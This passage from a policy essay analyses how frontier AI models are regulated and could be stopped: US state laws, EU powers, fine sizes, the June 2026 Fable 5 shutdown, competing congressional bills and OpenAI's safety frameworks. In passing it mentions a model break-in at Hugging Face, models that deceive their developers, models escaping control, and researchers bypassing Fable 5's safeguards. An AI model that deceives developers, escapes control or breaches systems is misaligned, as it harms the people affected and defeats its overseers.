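| Money to absorb losses | Capital requirements | None | None |
| Stopping work early | Limits on growth or particular activities | Halting a trial | No clear power over internal work |
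| Removing managers | Yes | Only in narrow cases | No |

The drug model has had some support in Washington. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested in spring 2026 that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. In May, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. The order he signed in June made the review voluntary.

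### Three state laws and the European Union

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and regularly give the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

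New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), both laws give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an independent third party with expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days.

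Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws together as essentially a national framework. That framework is for disclosure, and none of the laws requires a developer to get permission before a release. The maker of the imaginary model could therefore obey all three and launch today if its own safety framework allowed it.

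California's definition of a reportable incident covers a loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. A developer might have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face under another heading, on models that deceive their developers, but that heading exempts some tests. Legislators could close the gap by adding unauthorized access to other people's computers to the definition.

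The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also demand documents and order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. But companies don't need approval before a launch, so officials may learn of a danger only afterward. The EU's AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which could put an internal prototype beyond the Commission's powers.

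### Fines and the gain from haste

Based on figures in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. The maximum fines are small compared with this revenue.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, for each violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
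| Illinois, for each repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, 3 percent of a year's revenue at this rate | $2 billion | 11 days |

Even the EU figure is too high, because the law bases the cap on revenue in the preceding financial year. Anthropic took in only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, 3 percent of a year's revenue is $168 million, so the cap can lag behind a fast-growing company's current revenue.

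A month's revenue overstates the gain from releasing a model a month early, since the company's existing models stay on sale. The imaginary model gives a fairer comparison. Releasing it today earns the developer $1 billion and costs it an expected $400 million in damages, so a fine for skipping required tests would have to add $600 million to the expected cost to cancel the profit. If the maximum fine is $2 billion, there would have to be a 30 percent chance that the regulator imposes it in full. If the maximum is $1 million per violation, the regulator would have to impose the full fine for 600 separate violations.

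One advantage of a fine over damages is that a company can owe it even if no disaster follows. But if a developer would lose $6 billion to a rival by waiting, a guaranteed $2 billion fine wouldn't change its decision to release, while an order that also stopped the rival would.

### Ninety minutes to withdraw a model

The US government has shown that it can stop a model quickly without a law written for the purpose. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary review focused on hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models it covers. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security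 argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without some authority from Congress, and that the order cites none.

On 12 June the Commerce Department instead used its existing power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

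Researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied that other available models could already do the same, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate on future models and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

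No frontier developer's board is publicly known to have withdrawn a product so fast. But if Anthropic was right about the other models, the government removed one seller and left other dangerous models on the market. The order also led Anthropic's competitors to consult the government before launching. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model widely only after officials approved in July.

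Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, both call this arrangement involuntary licensing in practice, although the two organizations have different politics. This seems accurate, since a company that has seen a rival lose its best product can hardly treat the next request as optional.

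The rules of this system are secret. The administration said it completed the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. A month later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

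A secret standard gives a careful developer little guidance, because the developer's safety committee doesn't know which tests would satisfy the regulator and so can't ask for them.

### Two bills for Congress

The FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover development as well as release, so it could apply to an internal test. The largest developers would also undergo continuing assessments by licensed independent organisations, according to BillTrack50. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

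Anthropic circulated a different draft among legislators, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the two.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses developers | Licensed organisations | Evaluators who certify themselves and register |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
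| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Overridden, along with states' power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

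The imaginary model could cause far more than $1 billion in damage, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a 20 percent chance of a flaw makes the danger imminent. The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. The draft would also require the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, here the $4 billion of lost profit and benefit. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. A sensible judge would notice the $8 billion of expected harm in Commerce's petition, but the draft wouldn't require the judge to weigh it.

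Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic also has good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department after the events of June. But less than three months after Amodei signed a petition asking for tools to slow all frontier AI development, his company was promoting a bill that would make it hard to stop even one model.

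After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company will revise the bill.

Either bill would override state law, which is a serious drawback. The three state laws are weak, but three attorneys general can enforce them independently of one another and of the president. A single federal power to suspend models could be more valuable than all three laws if the official who holds it is willing to use it fairly.

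### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking the safety framework it publishes. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but also gives the company a reason to promise less.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its staff still use the older Preparedness Framework for release decisions. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one and points to these differences:

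| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside evaluators | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" seek their input |
| Internal safety advisory group | Judges risks and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The promises that matter most for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in are therefore in the document that California probably can't enforce under SB 53. A company might reasonably keep a short legal document separate from a more ambitious internal one, and OpenAI hasn't abandoned the older framework. OpenAI paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached critical hacking ability. But the framework didn't specify which safeguards such a model would need, so the company had to improvise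 them.

Raising the fine alone could make this problem worse, because lawyers would remove more promises. A legislature could instead specify what every framework must contain, including rules for internal models and the conditions under which development stops. Companies could then compete by promising more than the minimum.

Rules like these can strengthen a board. A director who asks for 90 days of tests because the law requires them doesn't have to win an argument about profit first. The rules would also strengthen stockholders' oversight claims, and an insurer could make compliance a condition of cover. But directors, insurers and juries may treat the legal minimum as proof of sufficient care. A developer could pass its Illinois audit despite having released a model that its own testers distrusted.

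### Two attorneys general and one developer

OpenAI's restructuring agreements give the attorneys general of California and Delaware a supervisory role that no official has over its competitors. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the beneficiaries of the OpenAI nonprofit, which its mission defines as all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments she obtained. One lets the Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, so narrowing the company's risk framework does not by itself weaken the committee.

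Leaders of the company and the nonprofit must meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices. The nonprofit must also give the offices 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a reduction in its own rights. This requirement could matter if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Three weeks is enough time to go to court if the office already understands the proposal. The agreements let an attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, so a lack of engineers on the state's payroll should not stop an office from acting.

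Outsiders can't tell how closely the two attorneys general monitor OpenAI. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, reviewed the commitments in September 2026 using public information. It judged that OpenAI may be in breach of three: putting the mission first on safety issues, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The attorneys general could find out more, but nothing about what they discuss in their meetings with OpenAI is public.

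The agreements can make OpenAI more careful, but even strict supervision would bind only OpenAI and wouldn't end the race between developers. If the attorneys general insisted on a long delay, Anthropic and Google could take OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI's directors could argue that the delay had harmed the mission.

### Expertise, capture and political favor

A regulator who can't understand a test report depends on the company that wrote it. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates frontier models under agreements with developers. According to the Atlantic Council, the center is underfunded, has no confirmed director and cannot restrict a model. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and had an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals.

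Finding a hundred engineers who understand frontier models and have no stake in a developer would be harder than paying them. At $1 million a year each, they would cost $100 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about 13 hours. Illinois lets its agency charge large developers what it costs to administer the law, and drug companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's work.

A regulator that depends on the industry for money and staff can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it supervises. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects a version of this under Anthropic's draft. He argues that without standards or licences, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developer.

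Companies' support for a law is weaker evidence of regulatory capture. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, which is the first in the country to require audits, according to the Daily Herald. They may have supported it because they want safety rules, because its fines are tiny, or both.

Political misuse is a more immediate danger than capture. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, three months before the Commerce Department's order, and Anthropic and the Pentagon were still fighting over the label in court. In the libertarian R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the institute's Adam Thierer said the administration's priorities had shifted to "taking down Anthropic". Conner warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or block a company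 while approving a competitor in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under secret rules the public might never find out.

The Atlantic Council recommends that Congress set public criteria for restricting a model, and that the government be required to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending one. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. War on the Rocks likewise recommends that the burden of proof stay with the government throughout.

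These rules would have exposed the June order to scrutiny, but they suit a product already on sale better than one awaiting release. Nobody could show ongoing harm from the hypothetical model before its launch. Its tests also take 90 days, so the government would have to renew the order twice, each time with new evidence, before the tests that could provide it were finished. For an unreleased model, a statute could let the regulator order a delay until specified tests are complete, up to a fixed limit. A judge could review the order within days while it remained in force, and the same tests would apply to every rival with an equally capable model.
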